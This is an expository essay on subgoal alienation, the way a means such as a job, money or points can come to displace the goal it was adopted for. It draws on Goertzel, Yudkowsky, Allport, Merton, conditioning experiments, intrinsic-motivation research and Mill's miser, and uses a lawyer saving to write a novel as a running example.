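# Subgoal Alienation: How a Means Can Displace the End It Was Meant to Serve

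## What subgoal alienation is

People often adopt one goal because it will help them reach another, and sometimes they keep the first after giving up the second. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called this subgoal alienation in *Goals and Meta-Goals* (2010). He had seen people he knew take high-paid, unrewarding jobs to save money for something else they wanted to do. After a while they cared less and less about that other goal, and the job became an end in itself.

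Goertzel doesn't say what the other goals were, so suppose that one of these people was a woman who joined a law firm, disliked the work, and meant to leave once she had saved enough to spend three years writing a novel. A *goal* is anything she acts to bring about. Working at the firm is a *subgoal* because she adopted it expecting it to help her reach another goal, called its *parent goal*. These labels are relative, since saving the money is the parent of doing the job and is itself a subgoal of taking three years off. The chain ends in a *final goal*, which she pursues for its own sake. For her that is the novel, unless she wants it only for fame, in which case the chain has one more link. A subgoal can have several parents, as when her salary also pays her mother's rent. She can also come to like legal work for itself while it is still paying for the novel. That alone is not alienation,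 because the job still serves the goal she took it for.

In the arithmetic of decision theory a subgoal has no worth of its own. What the job is worth to the lawyer as a means comes to

(chance of the novel if she keeps the job − chance of the novel if she leaves) × worth of the novel.

If the job raises her chance of finishing the novel from one in ten to six in ten, it is worth half as much to her as the novel, minus whatever she suffers at the office. If she stops wanting the novel, or the job stops making it more likely that she'll finish it, a perfectly consistent planner with no other reason to stay would quit. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the general version in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early book-length work on designing safe AI. Each state of the world that an action might produce is scored by how far it fulfils each final goal and how much that goal matters. The action's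 desirability is the sum of these scores, each weighted by the state's probability. This formula doesn't include subgoals, but people need them because nobody can calculate the whole sum for every choice. Once someone stores a subgoal as a separate item in memory, it can outlast the reasoning behind it.

Goertzel's definition covers one way this happens, in which a person derives a subgoal as a way of achieving another goal, abandons that other goal, and keeps the subgoal. He says the subgoal has then become a new top-level goal (his term for a final goal) by accident. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Pei Wang, a computer scientist who designs a reasoning system called NARS, describes something wider, which he calls "goal alienation". In his account, a "child" goal becomes an end whose pursuit may have little to do with its parent and may even prevent the parent from being achieved.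 He thinks no truly intelligent system can avoid this. Goertzel's definition fits the lawyer who has lost interest in writing but stays at the firm. Wang's also fits a lawyer who still wants to write her novel but has just accepted a partnership that will take up all her evenings.

Subgoal alienation, taken broadly, covers both women, but their situations differ. The lawyer who has lost interest in writing gives up nothing she still wants, so she has no conflict to notice. The new partner, by her own account, is losing something she wants now. There is also the person whose parent goal has been met. She needed enough savings for three years off, has enough for six, and keeps saving.

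The word "alienation" can mislead here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* defines it, in its usual philosophical sense, as a problematic separation between a self and something that properly belongs with it. In the tradition that includes Marx, work is alienated when the worker is compelled to do it and it develops none of her abilities. By that standard, the lawyer's work is probably alienated on her first day, when she does it only for the money. Subgoal alienation sets in later, possibly just as the work stops feeling alien to her.

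### Older names for it

Psychologists had been describing something close to this for more than a century before Goertzel. In his *Ethik* of 1886, Wilhelm Wundt wrote of the "heterogony of ends", roughly the growth of ends out of something other than themselves. His *Outlines of Psychology* (1897) explains that an action always has side effects that the person did not think of when forming the aim. Those effects enter into new motives, which change the old end or add another to it. For example, someone accepts a friend's invitation to an exhibition for the sake of the company, sees a painting, and goes home wanting to buy it. Wundt's idea is broader than subgoal alienation, since the painting was never a means to the pleasant evening and wanting it does not displace the friendship.

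The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, came much closer. Freud and William McDougall had traced every adult motive to a short list of instincts. Allport replied that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it, so that the tie between them is "historical, not functional". His examples include a wealthy banker who first went to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea, and a workman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job even where careful work loses him money. Another example, similar to Goertzel's job-holders, is a businessman, long since secure, who works himself into ill health and sometimes back into poverty to carry on his plans. Allport thought such autonomy was a normal part of growing up.

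Allport's evidence includes Pasteur's devotion to research, rats that keep up a habit after they have eaten their fill, and a mollusc that goes on burrowing to the rhythm of the tide in a laboratory tank. It seems unlikely that one process produces all of these, so "functional autonomy" is better read as the name of a result than as an explanation of it. McDougall had already raised a sharper objection, that if means can turn into motives, perfected skills such as walking and dressing should exert a stronger and stronger pull, which they don't. Allport answered that only unfinished things drive people. Someone learning to drive is eager to do it, whereas a practised driver does it to get somewhere, and a craft or a science holds people for life because they never complete it. If he was right, a job that the lawyer can fully master should stop driving her, while a career that always offers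 a further promotion should continue to. He could cite experiments in which people went back to interrupted tasks, though an interrupted laboratory task is very different from a career.

The sociologist Robert Merton moved the question from persons to organisations. In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) he had already mentioned groups in which activities first meant as instruments become ends in themselves. His essay of 1940 on bureaucracy, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), calls this the displacement of goals and explains it in four steps:

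1. A bureaucracy needs reliable behaviour, so it demands strict devotion to its rules.
2. Devotion turns the rules into absolutes, which officials no longer see as serving a set of purposes.
3. Officials then adapt badly to cases that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
4. The same devotion that makes the organisation efficient in general makes it inefficient in those cases.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had taken him out of the country during his five years of required residence.

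Merton regarded his account as the social half of Allport's. But an official who earns promotion and a pension by keeping to the rules may be pursuing his own goals efficiently, and the organisation's purpose may never have been his parent goal. In that case the rules have displaced the organisation's goal without any individual's subgoal separating from its parent goal. Merton saw this difficulty and said that self-interest was only part of the explanation, because officials also come to take pride in their routines and attach moral feeling to them. That change resembles what happened to Goertzel's acquaintances.

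Yudkowsky coined "subgoal stomp" in 2001 to describe a subgoal replacing a final goal. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Subgoal Stomp* equates the term with goal displacement and gives the example of a person who sets out to get rich in order to live better but becomes a workaholic with little interest in anything money buys. The entry also includes a manager who pays a bonus for each software bug fixed, and whose staff then produce bugs that are easy to fix. Nobody's goals change in this second example, since the staff are meeting the target their manager set, and the fault lies in her choice of target.

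In *Lost Purposes* (2007), Yudkowsky doubted that individuals are very prone to subgoal alienation. Someone who drives to the supermarket for chocolate and finds none doesn't keep opening and closing his car door, because that was only a step toward getting the chocolate. Yudkowsky rarely noticed people losing track of plans they had devised themselves. He blamed organisations, which can reward only what they can measure today, and long chains of cause and effect, in which each added link loses some information and some incentive. A student who takes a useless course because her degree requires it still knows why she is there, but the university has lost track of the purpose.

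Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagree about a factual question, and both rely on casual observation. The supermarket trip seems a weak test because it takes less than an hour, the driver keeps the chocolate in mind throughout, and nobody admires him for intermediate steps such as opening the car door. Goertzel's acquaintances had years to change and received a salary every month. Experiments are needed to find out whether a means displaces its end in a person's own plans under those conditions, and they must first distinguish subgoal alienation from several things that look the same from outside.

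### What looks like it

The lawyer still at the firm in her tenth year, with no novel, may be showing weakness of will. She wants to write and thinks she ought to resign, but every spring she puts it off until after the next bonus. Her considered ranking of the two goals has not changed, and she acts against it when the temptation is near. *Creating Friendly AI* gives a smaller example, in which a person's decision about eating a cookie depends on whether the cookie is in the room. A woman whose job has become her end would defend staying and plan for it years ahead. The distinction is less clear for the new partner who still wants her novel. If she regrets the partnership every evening, weakness of will may be the better description.

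She may also be wrong about the facts. She believes her savings are growing, but she has been spending them on rent, taxis and suits for years. The job is no longer a means to the novel, though she still treats it as one, and a bank statement would correct her mistake.

She may instead have changed her mind for reasons. She tried writing on two long holidays, found that she disliked the solitude, noticed that she was good at law, and decided that she would rather be a lawyer. Here too a subgoal has become a final goal, but not by accident. Goertzel's argument makes this distinction harder to draw. He argues that nobody can revise a top-level goal in the service of a goal, because the goal guiding the revision would then be the real top-level one. It would follow that every change in final goals is in some sense unplanned. But the lawyer did compare two lives, and she can say what counted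 in favour of each. If the comparison shows that she wanted absorbing work all along and had thought the novel was the best way to get it, then the novel was never strictly a final goal, and she has corrected a plan.

The last possibility is that she never much wanted the novel. She wanted money and standing, and the novel made a more attractive story. Goertzel raises this possibility about his own acquaintances and calls it a "poorly-aligned goal system", meaning that the goals a person thinks she has (her explicit goals) don't match the goals her actions seem to pursue (her implicit goals). He gives himself as an example. At his first company, Webmind, he believed he was giving roughly equal weight to making money and building advanced AI. Looking back, he puts the real weights at perhaps 30 per cent money and 70 per cent AI. These figures are a guess from memory, and inferring goals from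 behaviour needs care because, as Goertzel concedes, almost any behaviour can be described as the pursuit of something. Anyone who infers a person's goals only from her latest actions will conclude that she always wanted whatever she is now doing, and subgoal alienation will seem never to occur.

The evolution of human sexuality is a much-repeated example of subgoal alienation, but it does not fit the definition, because no individual held the parent goal. Goertzel calls sexuality a massive case because it emerged as a subgoal of reproduction and, especially since birth control, has become a top-level goal for most adults. However, natural selection favoured animals that desired sex because, in their surroundings, the desire led to offspring. No animal first wanted offspring, worked out that sex was the way to get them, and later forgot why. The GreaterWrong entry treats evolution as a case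 of subgoal stomp while granting that evolution is an optimisation process, not an agent. The analogy holds in outline, since something that spread because of its effects can continue after those effects stop. But it does not explain how a person's subgoal separates from its parent goal, which depends on memory, habit, commitment and reward within one life.

### Two tests

In the calculation given earlier, the worth of a means depends on how much the person wants the outcome and how much the behaviour helps bring it about. Experimental psychologists have a test for each factor.

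*Outcome devaluation* is a test of whether a behaviour continues after its outcome has been made worthless to the subject. In the standard form, developed by Adams and Dickinson in 1981, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then spoils the pellets for the rat, for instance by making it ill after it has eaten some. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it delivers no pellets, so the rat cannot learn anything new from the results. Whether the rat presses less than before shows whether it had been acting on what it expected to get and how much it wanted it.

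*Contingency degradation* breaks the connection between the behaviour and the outcome while leaving the outcome as attractive as before. Balleine's *Corticostriatal Intrusions* describes the version that researchers use with both rodents and people, in which they raise the probability of getting the outcome without acting. When a rat gets pellets just as often if it leaves the lever alone, pressing is pointless, and an animal that tracks the consequences of its actions should stop.

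Nobody can run these tests on a legal career, but the same conditions sometimes arise by chance. The lawyer may lose interest in her novel, or an aunt may leave her enough money for the three years, whether or not she works. The example assumes that she knows what has happened and that the salary serves no other purpose.

| What is going on | The novel loses its appeal | The aunt's money arrives | What else would tell it from subgoal alienation |
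|---|---|---|---|
| The job is still only a means | She leaves | She leaves | Nothing else needed |
| Subgoal alienation | She stays | She stays | |
| Weakness of will | She may well stay | She stays for now | With the money in hand, she says she ought to go |
| False belief about her savings | She leaves | She leaves | Nothing else needed |
| Reasoned change of mind | She stays | She stays | She weighed the two lives and can say how |
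| Self-deception about the novel | She stays | She stays | She would have stayed in her first year too |

The tests are best at distinguishing subgoal alienation from false belief, because better information corrects a false belief. They can also distinguish it from self-deception if someone applies them at two different times. A woman whose subgoal has become alienated would have left in her first year but stays in her tenth, while a woman who was deceiving herself would have stayed both times. Weakness of will and a change of mind are harder to distinguish, because the difference lies in what she thinks about her own conduct. The tests only show her behaviour, and her own report of what she thinks may be another rationalization.

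Both tests have problems even in the laboratory. A devaluation procedure may not actually make the outcome less valuable to the person. An earlier experiment by Schwabe and Wolf suggested that stressed people keep acting out of habit for a food they have already had enough of. When Buabang (2023) repeated the study in a new form and gave the food an aversive taste, stressed participants did take its value into account. Either habits give way once an outcome is bad enough, or the original behaviour was never habitual. An outcome can also lose value in one respect and keep it in another. For example, a novel that no publisher will take may still be worth writing. In contingency degradation, the subject has to notice that the action no longer affects the outcome, and someone who carries on may just be slow to notice. The tests are also not interchangeable. The review *Fractionating the all-or-nothing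 definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* warns that they may draw on different behavioural and neural processes, so a person could pass one and fail the other.

A lawyer who fails both, staying after the novel and the need for money have gone, may have acquired a new final goal, or she may be going to the office out of habit. Psychologists disagree about how separate habits and goals are. Some hold that habitual behaviour always depends on a goal, even if the goal is hidden, while Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue from human and animal studies that the context of a well-learned habit triggers the response directly, without a goal. The difference should show when something blocks the behaviour. If the firm closed, a lawyer for whom the job had become an end would soon contact other firms, while one with only a habit would be at a loss for a few weeks and might then remember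 the novel.

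## How the value of an end passes to the means

The lawyer took her job for the sake of the novel, so if she still wants the job once the novel is gone, the job must have acquired some value of its own. The oldest laboratory model of this is *conditioned reinforcement*, in which a neutral thing that regularly comes before a reward becomes rewarding itself. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes the usual demonstration. A light repeatedly comes on before a rat gets food, until the rat responds to the light alone, for instance by salivating. This is classical conditioning, the procedure Pavlov used with dogs. When the experimenter then gives the rat a lever that switches on the light but delivers no food, the rat presses it repeatedly.

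By itself this doesn't prove much, because the rat may press only because it expects food to follow the light, in which case the light is still a means. Parkinson and colleagues, whose experiment Rigoli recounts, ruled this out with outcome devaluation. Between the two stages they gave their rats the food, a sugar solution, together with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. A rat that wanted the light only for the sugar now had no reason to press, yet the rats kept pressing. This comes close to subgoal alienation, although the rats had never adopted the light as a step in a plan and had only experienced it coming before the sugar.

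A simple formula, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, accounts for the result. Each time the light appears, its stored value V moves part of the way toward R, the worth of whatever follows it:

new V = old V + α × (R − old V),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose the sugar is worth 10, the light starts at 0 and α is 0.2. After one pairing the light is worth 2, after two it is worth 3.6, and after ten about 8.9. Making the rat sick lowers the worth of the sugar, but V changes only when the light appears, so when the rat first meets the lever the light is still worth 8.9. Researchers call this *cached value*, meaning a value that the animal has stored from experience and does not work out afresh when the reasons for it change.

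The same formula implies that cached value should fade. If the light keeps appearing and nothing follows, R is 0, and ten more appearances lower the light's value from 8.9 to about 1. This is called extinction, and Rigoli confirms that conditioned reinforcers undergo it. Extinction may not be permanent. After ordinary classical conditioning, an extinguished response often returns when the animal meets the signal in a new place, but nobody has established whether conditioned reinforcers recover this way.

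Extinction limits how much conditioned reinforcement can explain. After the lawyer loses interest in the novel, her firm still pays her and her colleagues still admire her. Those rewards could maintain the job's value indefinitely. An unpaid job that impressed nobody should gradually lose its value.

### Two steps from the food

A signal can also pass its value to another signal. In *second-order conditioning*, a rat first learns that a light goes with food, then hears a click before the light, this time without food. Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland did much of the classic work on this in the 1970s. *SSCC TD*, a paper on a computer model of conditioning, describes the design of one of their experiments. The rats saw the light with two food pellets 84 times, then had 16 presentations of the click and 16 of the light. Two comparison groups each missed one of the pairings. Rats that received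 both pairings became active at the click, although food had never followed it.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't explain this, because R is 0 whenever the click sounds. A later theory, temporal-difference learning, uses the value of the next signal in place of R. In the example above, the first pairing would raise the click's value from 0 to about 1.8. But the light now appears without food and loses value, so the click's value would peak after four or five pairings, at about two fifths of the light's starting value, and then decline. Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, report a similar decline in animals. With many pairings, the second signal can become a sign that food is not coming.

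Holland and Rescorla then tested what happens to the two signals when the food loses its appeal. One method was to follow the food with high-speed rotation, which rats dislike. The rats' response to the first signal fell, but their response to the second did not. Extinguishing the first signal also left the response to the second intact, and Rescorla had already found the same with fear, using electric shock instead of food. Rigoli interprets this to mean that the further a signal is from the original reward, the less its value depends on that reward. If people work like this, long chains of subgoals should be more prone to alienation than short ones.

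There are reasons to be careful with this conclusion. Parkinson's rats kept working for a first-order light after the food had been spoiled, whereas Holland and Rescorla's rats stopped responding to theirs. Excitement at a light probably reflects what the rat expects next, while pressing a lever for the light probably reflects what the light itself is worth. Rigoli concludes that the first signal is both a means and an end. If so, excitement at the click is the wrong measure of the click's value. Nobody has yet tested whether rats will *work* for a second-order signal after the food has lost its value. The response to the click may be little more than a reflex to the sound. *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* discusses this explanation and studies for and against it.

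Whether the second signal keeps its effect after the first is extinguished also depends on the procedure. According to Gostolupce and colleagues, extinguishing the first signal weakens the second too when the two appear at the same time or are of the same kind, such as two coloured lights. Results with people are mixed. *Second-Order Conditioning in Humans* describes two studies in which sweating responses to the second signal survived extinction of the first, but neither had a comparison group that skipped the extinction. A better-controlled study found that people's judgments about what the second signal caused also survived, but another study found the opposite.

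### The raccoon that would not let go

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for zoos, fairs and television commercials. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes their failures, the best known of which involves a raccoon. They gave him food for picking up coins and dropping them into a metal box. With one coin, he rubbed it against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, he spent seconds and even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought him no food but grew worse with time, and the Brelands gave up on their planned display of a raccoon saving money.

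The Brelands thought the raccoon was treating the coins like food, though it looked like a miser who had forgotten what money is for. Raccoons rub and wash their food, which may strip the shell from a crayfish. The Brelands called the pattern *instinctive drift*, because learned behaviour drifts toward the species' instinctive feeding behaviour. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank began to drop them, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and didn't get enough to eat in a day. The rooting got worse when the pigs were made hungrier.

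Acquired value alone might explain why a raccoon would hoard a coin, but not why it would wash one. Instinct alone doesn't explain the washing either, since raccoons don't usually mistake metal discs for crayfish. Pairing the coins with food presumably caused the confusion. The Brelands report no comparison animals that handled coins without getting food, so their cases can't show how much each factor contributed. The pigs do show that a hungry animal can keep handling the means (coins) until it goes short of the end (food).

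### Wanting the signal

Researchers study something similar under better control in laboratory work on *sign-tracking*. In the test described in *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a lever appears in the cage shortly before food arrives somewhere else, and the rat doesn't have to touch the lever to get the food. Some rats, the goal-trackers, go to the place where the food will arrive. Others, the sign-trackers, go to the lever, and a third group switches between the two. All of them learn equally well that the lever predicts food, but sign-trackers find the lever more attractive than goal-trackers do and will even work to obtain it.

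The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge explain that attraction by separating *wanting* from *liking*. Liking is the pleasure a reward gives. Researchers can judge it from facial expressions, since rats and human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste. Wanting is the pull of a reward or its signal, and it depends heavily on the brain chemical dopamine. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still lick their lips when someone puts sugar in their mouths, but they make no effort to get it. In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive. An addict can then crave a drug, and be drawn to anything that signals it, while enjoying the drug no more than before.

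This matters for the lawyer because her job might come to pull on her more strongly without becoming more pleasant. She could feel driven to check her billable hours on holiday and not enjoy seeing the figure. If she said that she didn't even like the work, that wouldn't prove the job was still only a means. But it would also be hard to say that the job had become her goal, because a pull that she disowns looks more like weakness of will.

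It isn't clear that the attraction survives the loss of the reward. *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli* reports mixed results from animal studies, in which some sign-trackers ignored a change in the food's value and others adjusted to it. Recent work suggests that adjustment depends partly on whether the change and the later test happen in similar surroundings.

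The human evidence is weaker still. People seldom approach a signal and handle it, so researchers have to infer a person's type from where she looks or what captures her attention, as *When cues take the wheel*, a review of addictive disorders, explains. They have not agreed on a method, according to *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*. One review, *Understanding the shift to compulsion in addiction*, claimed that people mostly fall into two groups, sign-trackers and goal-trackers. The results in *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol* do not fit this claim well. The same researchers had earlier found fairly balanced numbers of sign-trackers, goal-trackers and people in between. Using a very similar procedure, they now classed most of their participants as goal-trackers, though the classifications were not very certain. Other laboratories have found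 mostly sign-trackers, or mostly people in between. The tendency is probably a matter of degree. Looking at a signal is also very different from giving something up for it, so these tests could not identify the people most likely to neglect an end for its means.

### Work that feels like its goal

Social psychologists have a theory that deals directly with human activities and what people do them for. In their 2018 paper, Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, describe *means-ends fusion*, the perception that an activity and its goal are one thing. They identify it with intrinsic motivation, the psychologist's term for doing something for its own sake, and treat it as a matter of degree. They name four conditions that strengthen it:

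- The activity and the goal have occurred together many times.
- The activity serves that goal and no other, and nothing else serves the goal as well.
- The activity resembles the goal.
- The goal follows the activity promptly.

Fishbach and Woolley note in *The structure of intrinsic motivation* that someone out for a stroll would find it odd to be asked what the stroll is for, but the same walk to the office is plainly a means. A professional course feels close to the goal of self-improvement and far from the goal of relaxing. Adding further purposes to an activity weakens its tie to the original one. When experimenters told children aged three to five that carrots or crackers would help them read or count, the children ate less of them. In a college cafeteria, turnips labelled as a healthy choice sold almost 30 per cent worse than turnips with an appetising description.

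The theory implies that the lawyer's job should fuse with earning, winning cases or being good at something, and hardly at all with the novel. Her salary arrives every month and praise may come the same afternoon, but the novel is years away, looks nothing like legal work, and could be paid for in other ways. A means can thus acquire value from the nearest rewards rather than from the goal it was meant to serve, which is one reason people can stay attached to it after losing that goal. The theory also suggests why Yudkowsky's driver doesn't grow attached to opening his car door. He opens it to go to work and the dentist as well as the supermarket, so the act isn't tied to any one goal.

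The fusion theory conflicts here with an older conjecture by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, that a signal paired with many different rewards becomes more valuable than a signal paired with one. Money was among his examples. Rigoli finds only modest experimental support for this conjecture, so money's strong appeal needs a separate explanation. The two ideas may concern slightly different things, since Skinner's is about how hard someone will work for a token and the fusion theory is about how much she enjoys the work.

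Fusion alone is not alienation, because the stroller who enjoys strolling hasn't lost any further goal by doing so. To test whether a fused activity can continue without its goal, psychologists can briefly remove the goal. In the *free-choice* test, they end the paid part of an experiment and see whether people carry on with the activity. This resembles contingency degradation, since the money is as attractive as ever but the activity no longer earns any.

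Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach used this test to study the timing of rewards in *It's about time* (2018). Their first study varied only which benefits of a news programme people thought about. Some thought about benefits they would get while watching, such as learning something new, and others about benefits that would come later, such as having something to talk about. The first group was more motivated to watch the programme for its own sake. The next two studies varied when people received a bonus for a task. An immediate bonus increased intrinsic motivation more than a delayed one and, in the third study, more than no bonus. In one comparison described in Fishbach and Woolley's review, people read an excerpt from a book and expected payment either immediately or in a month. Those who expected immediate payment enjoyed the excerpt more and were more likely to choose to continue reading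 in their free time.

According to *It's about time* (Kelley 2018), a Cornell news release that shares the paper's title, more people kept going after the reward stopped if their bonus had been immediate rather than delayed. The increase was almost 20 per cent, which could be relative or in percentage points, and percentage points would mean a much larger effect. The test took up only part of an experimental session, so it shows that liking can outlast payment by minutes, whereas in a career it would have to last for years. People may also have partly mistaken their pleasure at the money for liking the book.

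There is better evidence that enjoyment matters over longer periods. Fishbach and Woolley asked people in January how much they enjoyed working on their New Year's resolutions and how important the resolutions were. Enjoyment predicted who was still keeping to them two months later, but importance did not. Among students in a campus library, interest in the material predicted how long they studied, but the importance of the work did not. These are correlations, and people may enjoy something because they are doing well at it. But if enjoyment affects persistence nearly this much, a pleasant means has an advantage over an important end that is unpleasant to pursue. Someone who enjoys drafting contracts and finds writing fiction lonely could still rank her novel first but spend her evenings on contracts.

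### When rewards reduce interest

Earlier research seems to contradict this. In 1971 Edward Deci published three experiments on how outside rewards affect people's interest in a task. In one, he paid students to solve puzzles they already enjoyed, and after the pay stopped, they tended to spend less of their free time on the puzzles. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a retrospective on the work, describes the experiments as influential but far from definitive. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) provided the better-known demonstration, with young children who liked to draw. Some of the children drew expecting a "Good Player Award" with a gold star and a red ribbon. Later, when no award was offered, those children drew much less than before. Children who had received the award as a surprise did not lose interest, so the loss came from drawing in order to get the award rather than from the award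 itself.

In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed the free-choice experiments, including unpublished ones. Chicago Booth's *The Two Big Strategic Mistakes That Investors Make* summarises their review for general readers. They found that, on average, expected rewards such as money and prizes reduced people's later interest, while praise increased it. Deci and Ryan's explanation is that a reward can make people feel controlled. Fishbach and Woolley think the effect is broader. They point to an experiment in which children enjoyed a booklet that combined reading and colouring. When the researchers took away either activity, the children lost interest in the other. Losing one of its two purposes made the booklet seem poorer, even though nobody had bribed or controlled the children.

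The two sets of results can both hold because the participants had different reasons for doing the task. The children already drew for pleasure and had never been paid for it, so the award gave them a reason they didn't need, and they noticed when it was gone. Woolley and Fishbach's participants had signed up for paid work, so payment was already the purpose of the task, and paying sooner tied the two more closely together. Hossain and Li (2014), whom Fishbach and Woolley cite, tested this difference more directly. A small payment reduced interest in a task when they described the task as a favour, but not when they described it as additional work. Larger payments did not reduce interest in either case.

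The loss of interest may also be brief. Goswami and Urminsky (2017) found that people eased off after a bonus, apparently because they felt they had earned a rest, but soon returned to the task. The reconciliation is also weak because "one reward too many" is easy to diagnose after the event. Researchers can predict it only if they find out beforehand what people think the activity is for.

If the reconciliation is right, the children went through subgoal alienation in reverse. Drawing had been an end, the award made it a means, and it lost some of its appeal when it no longer earned an award. The lawyer could likewise lose some interest in writing her novel if she sold it in advance, chapter by chapter, to a publisher who later cancelled the contract.

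## How money, points and measures replace what they stand for

The miser is the standard example of someone for whom a means has become an end. John Stuart Mill discusses misers in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), where he defends the view that happiness is the only thing people desire for its own sake. Virtue looks like a counterexample, so Mill turns to other things that people first want as means and later want for their own sake, including money. He writes that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", because all its worth lies in what it will buy. Yet people often want to own money more than to use it, and this desire can keep growing as they lose interest in everything they might buy. Mill thinks that having money has by then become part of their idea of happiness.

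Mill explains the love of money by association. Money comes to please people because it has so often accompanied other pleasures. This is close to conditioned reinforcement, and both accounts imply that a miser who counts his savings every night and buys nothing should lose his fondness for money through extinction. Yet Mill says that the fondness can grow. Either the counting brings the miser something else, such as a feeling of safety, or association isn't the whole explanation.

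The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave a fuller account in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). He argues that someone facing a long series of steps does best to concentrate on the next one. The lawyer, for example, will draft a better contract if she forgets about her novel while she works, but the contract then gets all her attention and can start to feel like the goal itself. Money is the extreme case because it has no use of its own. Someone who has enough hammers for her work has no reason to want another, but money serves almost any purpose, so no amount of it is obviously enough.

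Simmel also saw an advantage in never spending money. Anything the miser bought might disappoint him, but money has no hidden qualities, so owning it can't. While he keeps it, he can still buy any of a thousand things, and buying one would use up some of that power. The lawyer's savings could likewise pay for a house, an early retirement or time to write a novel, until she resigns to write and commits them to the novel.

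But if Simmel is right about what money can do, wanting more of it is often sensible. A lawyer who keeps saving after giving up the novel may do so because money is useful for other things. This makes the outcome devaluation test very hard to apply, because an experimenter would have to devalue everything that money can buy.

In *Money as Tool, Money as Drug*, the psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley (2006) distinguished two kinds of theory about why people want money. In a *tool theory*, people want money only for what they can get with it. A *drug theory* proposes that money can work somewhat like drugs that act on the brain much as food or sex does, but without the biological benefit. Lea and Webley thought both theories were needed, because a pure tool theory can't explain some of the ways people treat money. For example, people react to the face value of a sum even when prices have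 changed, and they resist cash in some exchanges where they would welcome goods. They suggested that the instincts money acts on include those for trading and for playing with objects.

Lea and Webley acknowledged that the drug theory is a metaphor, and it covers a mixed collection of facts. A dinner guest who leaves a banknote on the table offends the host because of what it implies about their friendship, and this has little to do with craving. People who react to the face value of money rather than to what it buys may simply be doing poor arithmetic. If so, what looks like love of money could be a failure to think about what the money is for, and a reminder might correct it. A reminder would not change Mill's miser, who knows what money can buy and doesn't want those things. The experiments that follow all leave some doubt about whether people failed to think about the end or knew what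 it was and didn't want it.

### Points and ice cream

Points are easier to study than money because an experimenter can invent them and decide exactly what people can exchange them for. In *Medium Maximization* (2003), Christopher Hsee and colleagues define a *medium* as a token that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort. The token has no value in itself, but people can trade it for something they want.

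According to AcaWiki's summary of *Medium maximization*, one of the paper's four studies gave some students a choice between a six-minute task that earned a gallon of vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the vanilla. Other students had the same two tasks, but the shorter one earned 60 points and the longer one 100. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla or 100 points for pistachio. More than half of these students chose the longer task and took the pistachio.

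The points could only be exchanged for the ice cream, so both groups had the same two options. However, the experiment compared separate groups, so no student learned to work for points and then had to choose without them.

A made-up example shows how the reversal might happen. Suppose a student values the vanilla at 10 and the pistachio at 9, and each minute of work reduces that value by half a unit. The shorter task with vanilla is then worth 10 − 3 = 7 to her, and the longer task with pistachio is worth 9 − 3.5 = 5.5. Suppose she also gives every point a small weight of 0.05, even though she has already counted the ice cream, which is all the points are good for. The middle column below uses the points from the experiment. The last column raises the reward for the shorter task to 99 points, which can still be exchanged only for vanilla.

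| Option | No points | 60 or 100 points | 99 or 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes, vanilla | 7 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 7 + 4.95 = 11.95 |
| Seven minutes, pistachio | 5.5 | 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 | 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 |

When the shorter task earns 60 points and the longer one 100, she works the extra minute for the flavour she likes less. She goes back to vanilla if the shorter task earns 99, although only the number of points she will hand over at the end has changed. Any weight above 0.0375 per point produces the first reversal, because the longer task's 40 extra points have to make up for a loss of 1.5.

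Hsee and colleagues call this an *illusion of advantage* and describe two more. In the *illusion of certainty*, a medium makes a gamble look safe. Someone who works for a raffle ticket knows she may win nothing, but if the work earns 100 points that buy the ticket, she can feel sure of getting her 100 points. In the *illusion of linearity*, a medium makes diminishing returns look constant. Earning ten points an hour looks like steady progress, even if the points buy ice cream and the freezer has no room for a sixth gallon.

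The students probably had not come to love points, because they had only just encountered them and conditioned value normally takes repeated pairings. However, they may have learned from years of school marks and prices that a bigger number is better. They may also have used the points as information. In a shop, something that costs 100 is usually better than something that costs 60, so a student who hadn't thought much about pistachio could reasonably have taken its points as a recommendation. The weight of 0.05 in the example is consistent with both. Asking students to choose a flavour before they heard about any points would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a student who already had a preference would not need a recommendation.

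People make a similar mistake with money. According to research that Spiller and Ariely (2018) summarise, people don't adjust enough for the value of each unit of a currency, so a large quantity of a weak currency seems worth more than a small quantity of a strong one with the same buying power. One of the studies they cite, by Eldar Shafir, Peter Diamond and Amos Tversky (1997), tests whether people account for inflation. It describes two women who start on the same salary. Ann gets a 2 per cent raise in a year without inflation. Barbara gets a 5 per cent raise in a year when prices rise by 4 per cent, so her pay buys only about 1 per cent more.

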